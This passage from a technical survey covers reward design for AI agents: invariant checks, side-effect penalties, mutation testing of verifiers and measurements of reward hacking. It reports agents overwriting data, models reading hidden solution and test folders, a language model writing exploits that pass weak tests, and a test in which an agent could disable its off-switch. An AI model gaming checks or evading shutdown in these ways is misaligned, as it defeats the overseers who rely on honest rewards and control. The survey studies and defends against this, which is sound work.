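| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same combined score, although Sol overwrites data in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%. Sol makes up the difference by completing slightly more of the remaining tasks. The combined score alone therefore doesn't show that overwriting has increased.

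A gated reward combines the two in the same way, so the training curve can rise even as violations become more frequent. Recording separately whether each invariant held makes this visible, even if training uses only the combined result. In the warehouse, the designer could then see that violations of `reserved` had stopped while violations of `speed` were increasing.

The verdict also needs a third value for when the evidence is inconclusive. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) uses such a verdict while an agent is working. After an ambiguous reply from a tool, the paper's software checks the stored records and returns true, false or unknown. It repeats the call only if the answer is false. If the answer is unknown, perhaps because a recent write is not yet visible, it waits and checks again.

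The corresponding verdict for a reward is "untestable". The invariant "no goods are broken" would get this verdict in every run of the original warehouse simulator. The designer can see from a column of untestable verdicts that the simulator lacks a variable. Omitting the invariant or marking it as passed would hide the gap.

The designer still has to decide how an untestable verdict affects the reward. Counting it as a pass rewards behavior nobody checked. Counting it as a failure would make a gate reject every warehouse run and leave the policy with nothing to learn from. Leaving the run out of the update works if the evidence is missing for reasons outside the policy's control, but it works badly if the policy can remove the evidence, as when submitting a WorkArena form erased the flag for an extra field. In that case it is safer to count the run as a failure or to store the evidence where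 the agent's actions cannot erase it.

### When strict checks reject good work

When a task has several acceptable outcomes, an exact comparison with one reference database rejects all but one of them. In one Agent-Diff task, the agent must find when a colleague is free on Saturday evening and schedule an event then. If she is free for three hours, several start times are correct. The comparison would accept only one, but an assertion can accept any time within the free period.

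Task authors can avoid the problem by wording each request so that only one outcome is correct. *MUA-RL* (2025) says that τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks follow this rule. This wording takes careful work and rules out many ordinary requests that leave a choice to the agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that later audits found faults in τ-bench's tasks and rewards.

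Fields that vary for harmless reasons need an exemption, but the reward then ignores every change to those fields. This does little harm for an update time, but exempting a free-text description because agents word it differently would recreate the gap that Khurdi found in the approval task. An assertion can often restrict such a field without fixing its exact value, for example by allowing a new description only on the record that the user named.

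An overly strict check can cause the violation it should prevent. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues warn that such a check can trigger an unnecessary retry when a service is slow to show new records. A loose check that tests only whether an invoice exists will accept one with the wrong amount. Their formula for activating a customer tests the customer's status and activation time, but the task also requires exactly one welcome message. A run that sent two messages would satisfy the formula, so they have to count duplicates separately.

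More checks also make full success rarer. If a run independently passes each of ten checks with probability 80%, it passes all ten about 11% of the time, and about 60% of GRPO groups of eight would contain at least one successful run. With twenty checks, only about 9% of groups would contain one. Under a strict gate, all runs in the remaining groups would get the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

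Partial credit gives the policy more to learn from, but credit for keeping invariants rewards inaction. Suppose the warehouse reward were the fraction of the six checks passed, minus 0.01 per step, and the agent could end the run at any time. Doing nothing would pass every check except `requested` and earn 0.83, while honest carrying would earn 0.80. Partial credit should therefore depend on progress on the requested work, and a kept invariant should add nothing by itself. Agent-Diff comes close to this, since a run without side effects earns credit for each assertion it satisfies. A designer can also start training on short tasks, where the agent often passes every check, and add longer ones later.

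### Who decides what must stay the same

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out that software cannot infer a full postcondition from a tool call alone, so someone has to supply domain knowledge for each task to specify which changes are acceptable. Agent-Diff used language models to draft assertions about expected changes and forbidden side effects. Human reviewers then confirmed that the agent could carry out each task and adjusted how ambiguous the request was. This process makes it practical to write hundreds of tasks, but a model that drafts both the request and its assertions can overlook the same side effect in both.

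People also disagree about what a request permits, as the judges did over the unauthorised office writes. A user may welcome a comment on a linked ticket even though their employer would forbid it. The people harmed by an omission may have had no part in writing the task, like the customer whose order is waiting on shelf C.

Some of these decisions need to be made only once. The owner of the warehouse can require every task to conserve stock and respect reservations, and task authors can list the changes their own tasks permit. If a task has to override a general rule, as a delivery does when it raises total stock, its author can state the exception where others can review it. This reduces the work and makes omissions less likely. Someone still has to think of each general rule, however, which is why penalties that need no list are appealing.

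## Penalising side effects without listing them

A designer who can't list every invariant can instead subtract a penalty for changing things in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the task reward remains, the agent can still make large changes that its task requires. An omelette-making agent will break eggs if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it will walk around a vase if the detour adds only a few steps.

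The simplest version uses the start state as the baseline and counts every difference from it. Suppose the warehouse designer compares each shelf's recorded count at the end of the run with its count at the start, and subtracts 0.02 for each item of difference.

| Route | Reward before the penalty | Total change in counts | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest carrying | 0.80 | 20 | 0.40 |
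| Editing B's count | 0.99 | 10 | 0.79 |
| Taking from C | 0.92 | 20 | 0.52 |
| Fast handling | 0.90 | 20 | 0.50 |

Honest carrying changes two shelves' counts, while the count edit changes only one. The penalty therefore widens the edit's lead over honest carrying from 0.19 to 0.39.

### Changes that other people make

A start-state penalty also penalises the agent for other people's actions. Suppose a clerk packs the waiting order during the run and takes ten of the twelve items on shelf C, as planned. C's count then differs from its starting value by ten, which lowers the robot's reward by 0.20. If the robot could prevent this by standing in the clerk's way for five steps, doing so would raise its total reward by 0.15.

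Krakovna and colleagues tested for such interference in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Without a penalty, the agent usually left the dish alone. It knocked the dish off when trained with either of two more refined penalties, relative reachability or attainable utility (both explained below), with the start state as the baseline.

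A better baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing from the start. The clerk would have taken those items anyway, so the robot is not penalised for them. But this inaction baseline can make an agent undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With five of the eight penalties tested, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

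The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that step only, so the agent is penalised for each effect once and gains nothing by reversing it later. On its own, this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Simulating inaction from both the state after the action and the state after doing nothing, then comparing the outcomes, fixes this but requires a model of the environment.

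*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that this remedy does not cover. An agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the stepwise penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends returning to the baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start.

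In both vase examples, the agent can reverse an effect of its own action. People want it to reverse the effect of opening the door but not the rescue of the vase, because the task was to rescue the vase. A baseline that depends only on what happens when the agent does nothing can't distinguish the two cases.

### Relative reachability

Counting differences treats a crate that has moved a metre like a crate stuck in a corner. Relative reachability instead measures which states the agent can still bring about. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

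$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline,

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

For example, suppose a crate can stand at one of four places in a row. Each push moves it one place, but the fourth place is a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it. The crate starts at the first place and would stay there if the agent did nothing, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Pushing the crate to the second place lowers the reachability of the first from 1 to 0.9 and doesn't lower that of any other place, so the penalty is 0.1/4, or 0.025. Pushing it into the corner lowers the reachability of the first three places from 1,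 0.9 and 0.81 to 0, so the penalty is 2.71/4, or about 0.68.

A simpler penalty, $1 - R(s_t;s'_t)$, depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so breaking one vase incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed the effect in the box-pushing environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where either push is irreversible but only one leaves the box stuck in a corner. With all three baselines, the simpler penalty failed to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner, while relative reachability succeeded.

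The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which quickly becomes impractical. The warehouse's 57 items can be divided among three shelves in 1,711 ways, giving about 2.9 million pairs. With a fourth shelf, there would be 34,220 ways and about 1.2 billion pairs.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best expected return on auxiliary goal $i$ after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the reward becomes

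$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

In the warehouse, we assume the designer has disabled stock corrections, and we treat each route as a single action. One auxiliary goal is to return to the charging point. Its value is 0.82 if the robot does nothing and 0.79 after it finishes at shelf B. The other is to have the reserved items on C when a trolley collects them soon after the run. Its value is 0.95 if the robot leaves C alone and 0 if it has taken ten of those items, because it can't return them in time. The table uses $\lambda = 0.67$, the paper's default.

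| Route | Reward with the charging goal only | Reward with both goals |
|---|---|---|
| Honest carrying | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Taking from C | 0.89 | 0.55 |

AUP protects C's stock only if one of the auxiliary goals depends on it. A designer who adds that goal by hand must already have thought of the invariant, but Turner and colleagues claim that random goals often also work. They usually drew 30 random reward functions, and in one test five were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. They argue that destructive actions make many goals harder to achieve, so even an uninformative sample will usually include some of those goals.

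AUP penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue other goals because of a test in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. Disabling the switch leaves the agent better able to pursue almost any goal than if it had shut down, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder desirable changes.

Turner and colleagues compared several versions of attainable utility preservation (AUP) with relative reachability on five small grid tasks. The full version of AUP succeeded on all five, while relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed on two. Changing AUP's baseline or penalising only losses also produced failures. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses AUP's baseline and penalises absolute differences, so the comparison doesn't establish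 that auxiliary goals are better than reachable states. The full version of AUP also had a perfect model of the environment, and a version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

### Future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues derives a similar incentive from the idea that someone may want the agent to do another task later in the same place. It adds a reward for being able to do such tasks,

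$$r_{\text{future}}(s) = \beta\,D(s)\sum_i p_i\,V_i(s).$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $V_i(s)$ is the value the agent could achieve on that task from its current state $s$. $D$ is 1 at the end of the current task and $1-\gamma$ before then. In the paper, every state is equally likely to be the goal of the next task.

This reward alone encourages interference, because an agent that takes food from a hungry person keeps the option of using the food later. The paper therefore adds a reference agent that does nothing during the current task. When nothing in the environment is random, a future task then counts only as much as the lower of the two agents' values,

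$$\min\big(V_i(s),\,V_i(s')\big),$$

where $s'$ is the reference agent's state.

Suppose a room contains a vase and a plate of food that someone is about to eat. Two future tasks are equally likely, one involving the vase and one the food. Each takes two steps if its object is still there and is impossible otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 1$, the auxiliary rewards at the end of the run are as follows.

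| State at the end | Without the reference agent | With the reference agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, food eaten | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Vase broken, food eaten | 0 | 0 |
| Vase intact, food taken away | 0.98 | 0.49 |

With the reference agent, breaking the vase still reduces the agent's reward by 0.49, but taking the food away does not increase it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such deterministic environments, no policy earns more auxiliary reward than doing nothing. The incentives are then the same as those of relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

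In the paper's experiments, the exact method avoided all side effects and interference in four small environments. It ran out of memory in a fifth, a puzzle with three boxes, where a neural-network approximation reduced side effects from 3 per run to about 1.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that the future-task method and AUP protect the agent's own options. This matters in the warehouse because the clerk, not the robot, needs C's stock. If the robot can refill the shelf later, it has lost few of its own options, even though the clerk may already have missed a delivery.

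### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in much larger environments using SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones, and it can destroy green patterns in the process. The task reward ignores green cells, but a separate score compares their final arrangement with the one that would have developed without the agent.

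SafeLife has billions of states, too many for the agent to learn to pursue random goals defined over all of them. The researchers let it explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The agent learned that reward's value function for a million steps, then trained on the task with the AUP penalty, usually for 3.9 million steps. The table compares the results with those of PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

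| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Task reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Creating grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Creating grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Creating grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent penalised for every difference from the start state caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the static tasks, but earned less reward. On the last task, where cells appear without the agent's help, it usually earned no reward.

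These results are encouraging, but some had no good explanation. Turner and colleagues were surprised that four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, since more had helped in the earlier grid tasks. A much stronger penalty made the agent stop moving. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. But a further test on the first task used a new level for every run, and AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO. The score counts only damage to green cells, so it doesn't measure whether AUP prevented other harm.

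### Reversibility checks for language-model agents

Several papers from 2026 apply related ideas to language-model agents, mainly as checks that run while the agent works. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the closest to AUP. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts the penalty's strength as violations occur.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) block tool calls that an agent could not reverse. Before a call that changes data, their software searches a handwritten list for calls that would undo it. It scores the resulting sequence by its weakest step, so one irreversible step gives a score of 0, and blocks any call that scores below 0.80. They tested six models on three types of customer service task in tau2-bench. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. It rose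 by 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks for four models, but fell on all three types for the strongest model.

Kang and colleagues caution that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the software prevents. A fixed threshold is also less flexible than a penalty. A customer may ask for a cancellation that nobody can undo, and a strict threshold blocks it however much the customer wants it.

Reversible actions aren't always safe either. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested ways of reversing an agent's edits to a file after someone else had also changed it. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the changes preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added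 later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a penalty for differences from the starting state would have been zero despite the lost row. The tests were small and artificial, and Waghmare and Sufi used them to examine their own system for classifying tools.

An explicit penalty is more direct when the designer knows who might suffer. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which risk harming an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. This penalty needed information about the absent team, which a general penalty on change does not use.

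### What the warehouse penalties miss

The robot can undo a count edit with a second correction command, so a penalty on lost reachability barely affects the edit. The command also makes other changes look reversible, because it lets the robot set all three counts to any values in three steps. If only the counts matter and $\gamma$ is 0.99, no state's reachability can fall by more than $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 0.03, whatever the robot does to the stock. Honest carrying and taking from C each change two counts, so the penalty hardly separates them. The count edit changes only one, so it receives a smaller penalty.

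Disabling stock corrections removes the count edit, but reachability is still a poor guide to the robot's other options. The robot could return C's items in 8 steps, whereas returning A's would take 20. If the penalty depends on how hard it is to restore the original counts, it is about 0.08 for taking from C and 0.18 for honest carrying. The reserved stock matters because somebody needs it at a particular time, and a measure of reversibility doesn't account for that.

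None of the three methods can penalise fast handling, because the simulator has no variable for breakage, so fast and careful handling leave the same options for future tasks. Adding more auxiliary goals doesn't help, because a goal such as "deliver undamaged goods" can't be defined when the state doesn't distinguish damaged goods from whole ones.

### Inferring what people want kept

Other methods use information from people to find out which changes matter. They need different things from the designer and the simulator.

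| Method | What the designer must provide | What the simulator must represent |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | A reward that works correctly in the training environment | The features that might matter elsewhere |
| Preferences from the initial state | A starting state that people arranged to suit themselves | The features that people arranged |
| Questions about features | Answers about which features may change | Each of those features as a separate variable |
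| Expectation alignment | A model of what the designer thinks the agent can do, and answers to questions | The agent's actual abilities and the states the designer cares about |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It considers other rewards that are consistent with the written reward in the training environment, then chooses cautiously when those rewards favour different actions in a new environment. Suppose the warehouse robot trained in a building without reserved stock. Its written reward would be consistent both with a designer who cares about reserved stock and with one who doesn't. A cautious robot would therefore leave shelf C alone when it first encountered it.

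The method offers no such protection if shelf C was already in the training simulator, because it assumes the written reward is correct there. The robot would then take the designer's oversight as evidence that C's stock doesn't matter. Krakovna and colleagues add that a cautious robot also avoids new states that would be beneficial.

Shah and colleagues (2019) looked for evidence of people's preferences in the starting state instead. If a vase is still intact in a room that people use, they have presumably taken care not to break it, so the agent should avoid breaking it too. Krakovna and colleagues expect this approach to cause interference when the environment changes by itself, because it uses the starting state as the baseline. In the warehouse, the stock set apart on C might suggest that someone is saving it. But a script usually sets up a simulated warehouse, and an arrangement it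 generated at random is not evidence of anyone's preferences.

An agent can also ask the designer which features it may change. Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a method in which the designer states some of these features and the agent chooses which others to ask about. A robot using this method could ask whether it may change C's count, but it couldn't ask about breakage, because the simulator has no feature for it. Choosing the questions can also take a lot of computation. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) tested the method on small grid tasks with every feature initially unknown, and it solved none of them within 30 minutes.

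Mechergui and Sreedharan's method assumes that the designer chose a reward because they believed it would lead the agent to visit the states they expected. Each expectation limits how often the agent should visit a set of states, with later visits counting for less. For example, "never leave the recorded total at 67" sets that frequency to zero. A reward is misspecified if some optimal policy for the agent breaks an expectation, even though the reward would have worked if the designer's beliefs about the agent had been true.

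This definition leads to an objection to inverse reward design. Suppose an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the designer has mixed up the switches. Any reward that leads the agent to the safe state in the designer's mental model leads it to the unsafe state in reality, so recovering the reward the designer had in mind would not help. The expectation that the agent should reach the safe state remains valid in both the mental model and reality.

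The method uses the designer's model to find states that every optimal policy visits, which may be goals, and states that no optimal policy visits, which may be forbidden. The agent then looks for a policy that, in its own model, reaches all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states. If there isn't one, the agent asks the designer about the states that cause the conflict.

Suppose the warehouse designer believes that the robot can only carry items from A to B at normal speed. Every optimal policy in this model does just that, so states with a false total or missing stock on shelf C belong to the possibly forbidden set. The robot can avoid them by also carrying items only from A to B, without asking any questions. But if the designer knew that the robot could reach C and failed to notice the shortcut, the optimal policy in the designer's model would take C's stock. The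 method would then classify taking stock from C as acceptable, because it assumes that the designer correctly works out what the reward will lead to.

On five types of grid task with up to 144 cells, the method needed an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions per problem and took less than four minutes. It broke no expectations, which its design guarantees when its assumptions hold. A simplified version of inverse reward design broke about one to six. This comparison is weak evidence about the original version, because the simplified one skips the step that infers which rewards are plausible. The researchers also gave their method the designer's model and had a program answer every question correctly.

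Even perfect answers would not help the robot avoid breaking goods. Mechergui and Sreedharan allow the designer's model to be simpler than the agent's, as long as each state in the agent's model corresponds to one in the designer's. For breakage, the agent's model is the simpler one. The designer distinguishes whole goods from broken ones, but both correspond to the same simulated state, so the robot cannot identify the state it should avoid.

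## Testing whether a reward covers its invariants

After writing checks or adding a general penalty, a designer can find out which violations the reward still misses by breaking each invariant on purpose before training and seeing whether the score falls. Abrich found the gaps in AppWorld and WorkArena this way, and the method works for any reward that can score a replayed run.

### Planting violations

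Mutation testing comes from software engineering. A programmer makes small faulty changes to a program and counts how many of the faulty versions, called mutants, fail the program's tests. To test a reward, the tester creates mutants by editing correct runs to contain one violation each. The tester confirms each violation without relying on the verifier, then compares the scores.

Abrich's protocol assigns each edited run to exactly one class. There are separate classes for runs that the environment refused, edits that did no harm, and runs that passed but whose effect nobody read back. After a repair, the patched verifier must reject the edited run and still pass the correct one. The second condition rules out a verifier that rejects everything.

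The mutation score is

$$M = \frac{D}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of mutants with a confirmed violation and $D$ is the number that the reward detects. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on regression tests for software agents, also reports a separate score for each class of mutant.

Suppose the warehouse owner also bars robots from a marked staff walkway. The table gives seven mutants of the honest run, which ends with counts of 30, 15 and 12.

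| Mutant | Counts at the end (A, B, C) | Original reward | Six checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after nine items | 31, 14, 12 | Detects | `requested` |
| Carries nine and raises B's count by one | 31, 15, 12 | Misses | `total`, `no_edits` |
| Carries nine and corrects the counts of A and B | 30, 15, 12 | Misses | `no_edits` |
| Takes one of the ten items from C | 31, 15, 11 | Misses | `allowed`, `reserved` |
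| Borrows an item from C and returns it | 30, 15, 12 | Misses | `reserved` |
| Carries one item above the speed limit | 30, 15, 12 | Misses | `speed` |
| Crosses the staff walkway | 30, 15, 12 | Misses | None |

The original reward has a mutation score of 1/7 (14%), and the six checks score 6/7 (86%). The checks miss the walkway mutant because `allowed` permits the robot's position to change and no other check reads it. The log records that position after every command, so the designer can catch this mutant without changing the simulator.

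These percentages depend on which mutants the tester chose. Without the mutant that stops after nine items, the original reward would score zero, so a list of results by invariant is more useful than the total. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses a similar idea to reward an agent for writing good tests. It plants faulty versions of a program, drawn from five classes of fault. A test that only confirms the reported error is gone catches at most one of these versions.

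Deleting `total` would leave the warehouse score at 86%, because `no_edits` also rejects the mutant that `total` catches. None of the seven mutants tests the conservation rule by itself. If the simulator's collision code counts an item dropped at a shelf's edge as being on both A and B, a run that uses this fault would test the rule by itself, because its log contains no stock correction for `no_edits` to reject.

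The tester also has to choose evidence that can show the violation. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) notes that some faults cause a forbidden tool call without changing the record of how agents coordinate. In the warehouse, the tester can't detect four of the seven mutants from the final counts. Breakage remains untestable, and the designer should report this beside the score so that readers don't take it to mean 86% of everything that matters.

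### What a clean result proves

Suppose a verifier rejects every one of 60 violating runs. If it passes a share $p$ of such runs in general, the chance of seeing no passes in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest pass rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

or roughly $3/n$. For 60 runs it is 4.9%, so the verifier could still be passing about one violation in twenty. Bringing the limit down to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

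A 5% pass rate is enough for training to find the shortcut, because even a rare shortcut can spread quickly, as in the earlier warehouse calculation.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and variants of one task template usually aren't. The AppWorld tests that accepted a duplicate did so in all three variants of each affected template. If 60 runs cover three variants of each of 20 templates, and the variants always agree, the test contains only 20 independent results and the limit rises to 14%. For partial agreement, a standard correction divides the number of runs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of variants per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 60 runs count as 30 and the limit is 9.5%. Replaying a run against a deterministic verifier adds no independent results.

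Even a large clean sample is evidence only about violations like those it contains. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, distinguishes scores used to select among existing runs from scores used in training. In selection, errors average out over the collection of runs. Training pushes the policy toward runs that score well, so one rare kind of run that the verifier misjudges can ruin the reward.

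### Searching for runs that pass wrongly

Testers can measure detection by planting violations, but to find out what a policy might exploit, they have to search. One way to search is fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs to find ones it handles badly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls written as structured text, and short Python programs. Each kind of verifier had a version with deliberate mistakes and a stricter version, and both versions graded the same cases in ten repetitions.

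| Verifier | Wrong answers per repetition | Passed by the faulty version | Passed by the stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 87% | 0% |
| Python programs | 100 | 56% | 0% |

These figures don't show how common such mistakes are, because Ray inserted the mistakes. Ray also designed the stricter versions to correct those same mistakes, so their clean results are weak evidence about other errors.

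Ray added checks to the tool-call verifier one at a time. The share of wrong calls that passed fell from 87% to 75% with a check on the tool's name, then to 37% with a check on the argument values. At that point the verifier checked all the requested content but still accepted extra fields and duplicate keys. Rejecting those reduced the share to 12%, and requiring the reply to be exactly one valid object reduced it to zero. The nonzero shares are close to 7/8, 6/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and Ray's fuzzer makes eight kinds of change to a tool call, so the shares seem to reflect how many kinds of error each version missed rather than how often a policy would make them.

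Ray also replayed cases against existing open-source validators. math-verify passed 10 of 60 wrong answers. Each of those 10 mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on the format the task demands. jsonschema rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. That set contained no correct calls, so the rejection rate alone would have made the tool look perfect. Pairing each mutant with a correct run prevents this mistake.

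In 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, a simple trial-and-error search took at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that passed. A small policy-gradient algorithm choosing among fixed answer templates reached a reward of 0.97 on the faulty arithmetic verifier, but only 17% of its answers were correct under the stricter one. Ray trained no neural network, and the search did not have to generate new exploits because the templates already contained several.

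### Screening training tasks

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write exploits for programming tasks. Each exploit was a code change meant to be wrong but still pass the task's existing tests. At least one wrong solution passed in 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software projects. A single attempt was enough for 9 of these tasks, and the other 5 took further rounds that used the failed attempts as feedback. On R2E-Gym, another set of programming tasks, wrong solutions passed in 4 of 16 usable tasks after a single attempt at each. A stronger attacker would probably succeed on more tasks.

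The screen gives each task a quality score,

$$0.35\,V + 0.30\,(1-H) + 0.20\,F_1 + 0.15\,D.$$

Here $V$ measures how well the tests separate good solutions from bad ones, and $H$ is the share of wrong solutions that pass. $F_1$ measures how well a language-model judge agrees with the test results, and $D$ estimates how much a model could learn from the task. Rajan keeps tasks that score above 0.70, repairs those between 0.40 and 0.70, and drops the rest. This rule keeps 38 of 50 tasks unchanged, so at least 2 of the 14 with a known exploit are among them. If a third of the wrong solutions pass, the task's score falls by only 0.10. A weighted average can help rank tasks for repair, but a known exploit should count against a task whatever its other scores.

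Rajan also compared the results of 134 published model submissions. On tasks of similar difficulty, pass rates were 14 percentage points higher where the screen had found an exploit, which suggests that weak tests inflate scores. The narrow confidence interval, from 12 to 16 points, is less convincing because all the submissions attempted the same 14 weak and 35 stronger tasks. A few unusually easy tasks in the weak group would raise nearly every model's result.

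Claude wrote 105 additional tests to block the exploits, but the correct solution failed 65 of them, in some cases because the test expected the opposite of what the program should do. A language-model judge that read the new tests without running them had approved repairs for 10 of 11 weak tasks. Running each test on the correct solution first, and replacing it if the solution failed, produced accepted repairs for 9 of the 11.

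Neither Ray nor Rajan planted hidden side effects in agent tasks. Their methods would work for this if the generator produced runs that complete the request and also change something else, but the tester would need a state check to confirm the extra change.

### Environments that recognise an exploit

A designer can also leave a known gap open and record whether a policy uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants exploits in an existing environment, each with a function that returns 1 when an action triggers it. Its version of TextArena, a collection of text games, gives the agent a file system that may contain a hidden solution, game code with a bug, or the opponent's instructions. Reading the solution file sets a flag, so nobody has to judge the transcript.

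Across twelve models and 21 games, the average exploit rate was 17.2%. It ranged from 3.8% for tampering with an opponent's instructions to 34.8% for using a bug in the rules. In a longer test on Wordle, models that had read the solution in one game nearly always did so again in later games.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, did the same with 89 programming and system administration tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder called `admin` and logged any access to them across 2,225 attempted runs. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs. A general instruction to avoid unintended shortcuts reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to read solutions or tests reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of runs without a warning, 59.8% with the general instruction, and 16.3% when told not to read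 the folder.

The flag shows that an agent opened a file, but not that it knew it shouldn't. The paper describes the folder's README as a notice not to explore the folder, but the README text printed in the paper only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests and then told the user in its final report. The rates without a warning therefore include some behaviour that a user might not mind.

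Roth and colleagues call their measurements sound but not complete, because each flag marks a real access but other exploits go unrecorded. Exploit rates also don't transfer well between environments. Of four models, GLM-5.2 exploited this benchmark most often but exploited another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, least often.

For side effects, the planted gap could be a record that the agent has no legitimate reason to change. For example, a scheduling task might include a colleague's existing appointment at the only convenient time and log whether the agent deletes it. This tests whether a policy takes a shortcut the designer already knows about when the reward allows it.

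### Held-out verifiers and alarms

Tests before training can't cover behaviour that only appears later. The developers of Gaia2 discovered one flaw in their verifier because a policy in training had begun to exploit it. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the same runs at each checkpoint with the training verifier and with a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained on. The share of the improvement that the panel confirms is

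$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in score from the first checkpoint to the last. If the training score rises from 0.40 to 0.90 and the panel's score from 0.38 to 0.48, the panel confirms one fifth of the gain. A negative ratio means that the panel's score fell while the training reward rose. The ratio is unstable when the training score has barely changed, so Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both changes as well.

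The panel helps only if its verifiers use different evidence. For example, three verifiers that compare only the warehouse's start and end counts would all miss the double count edit.

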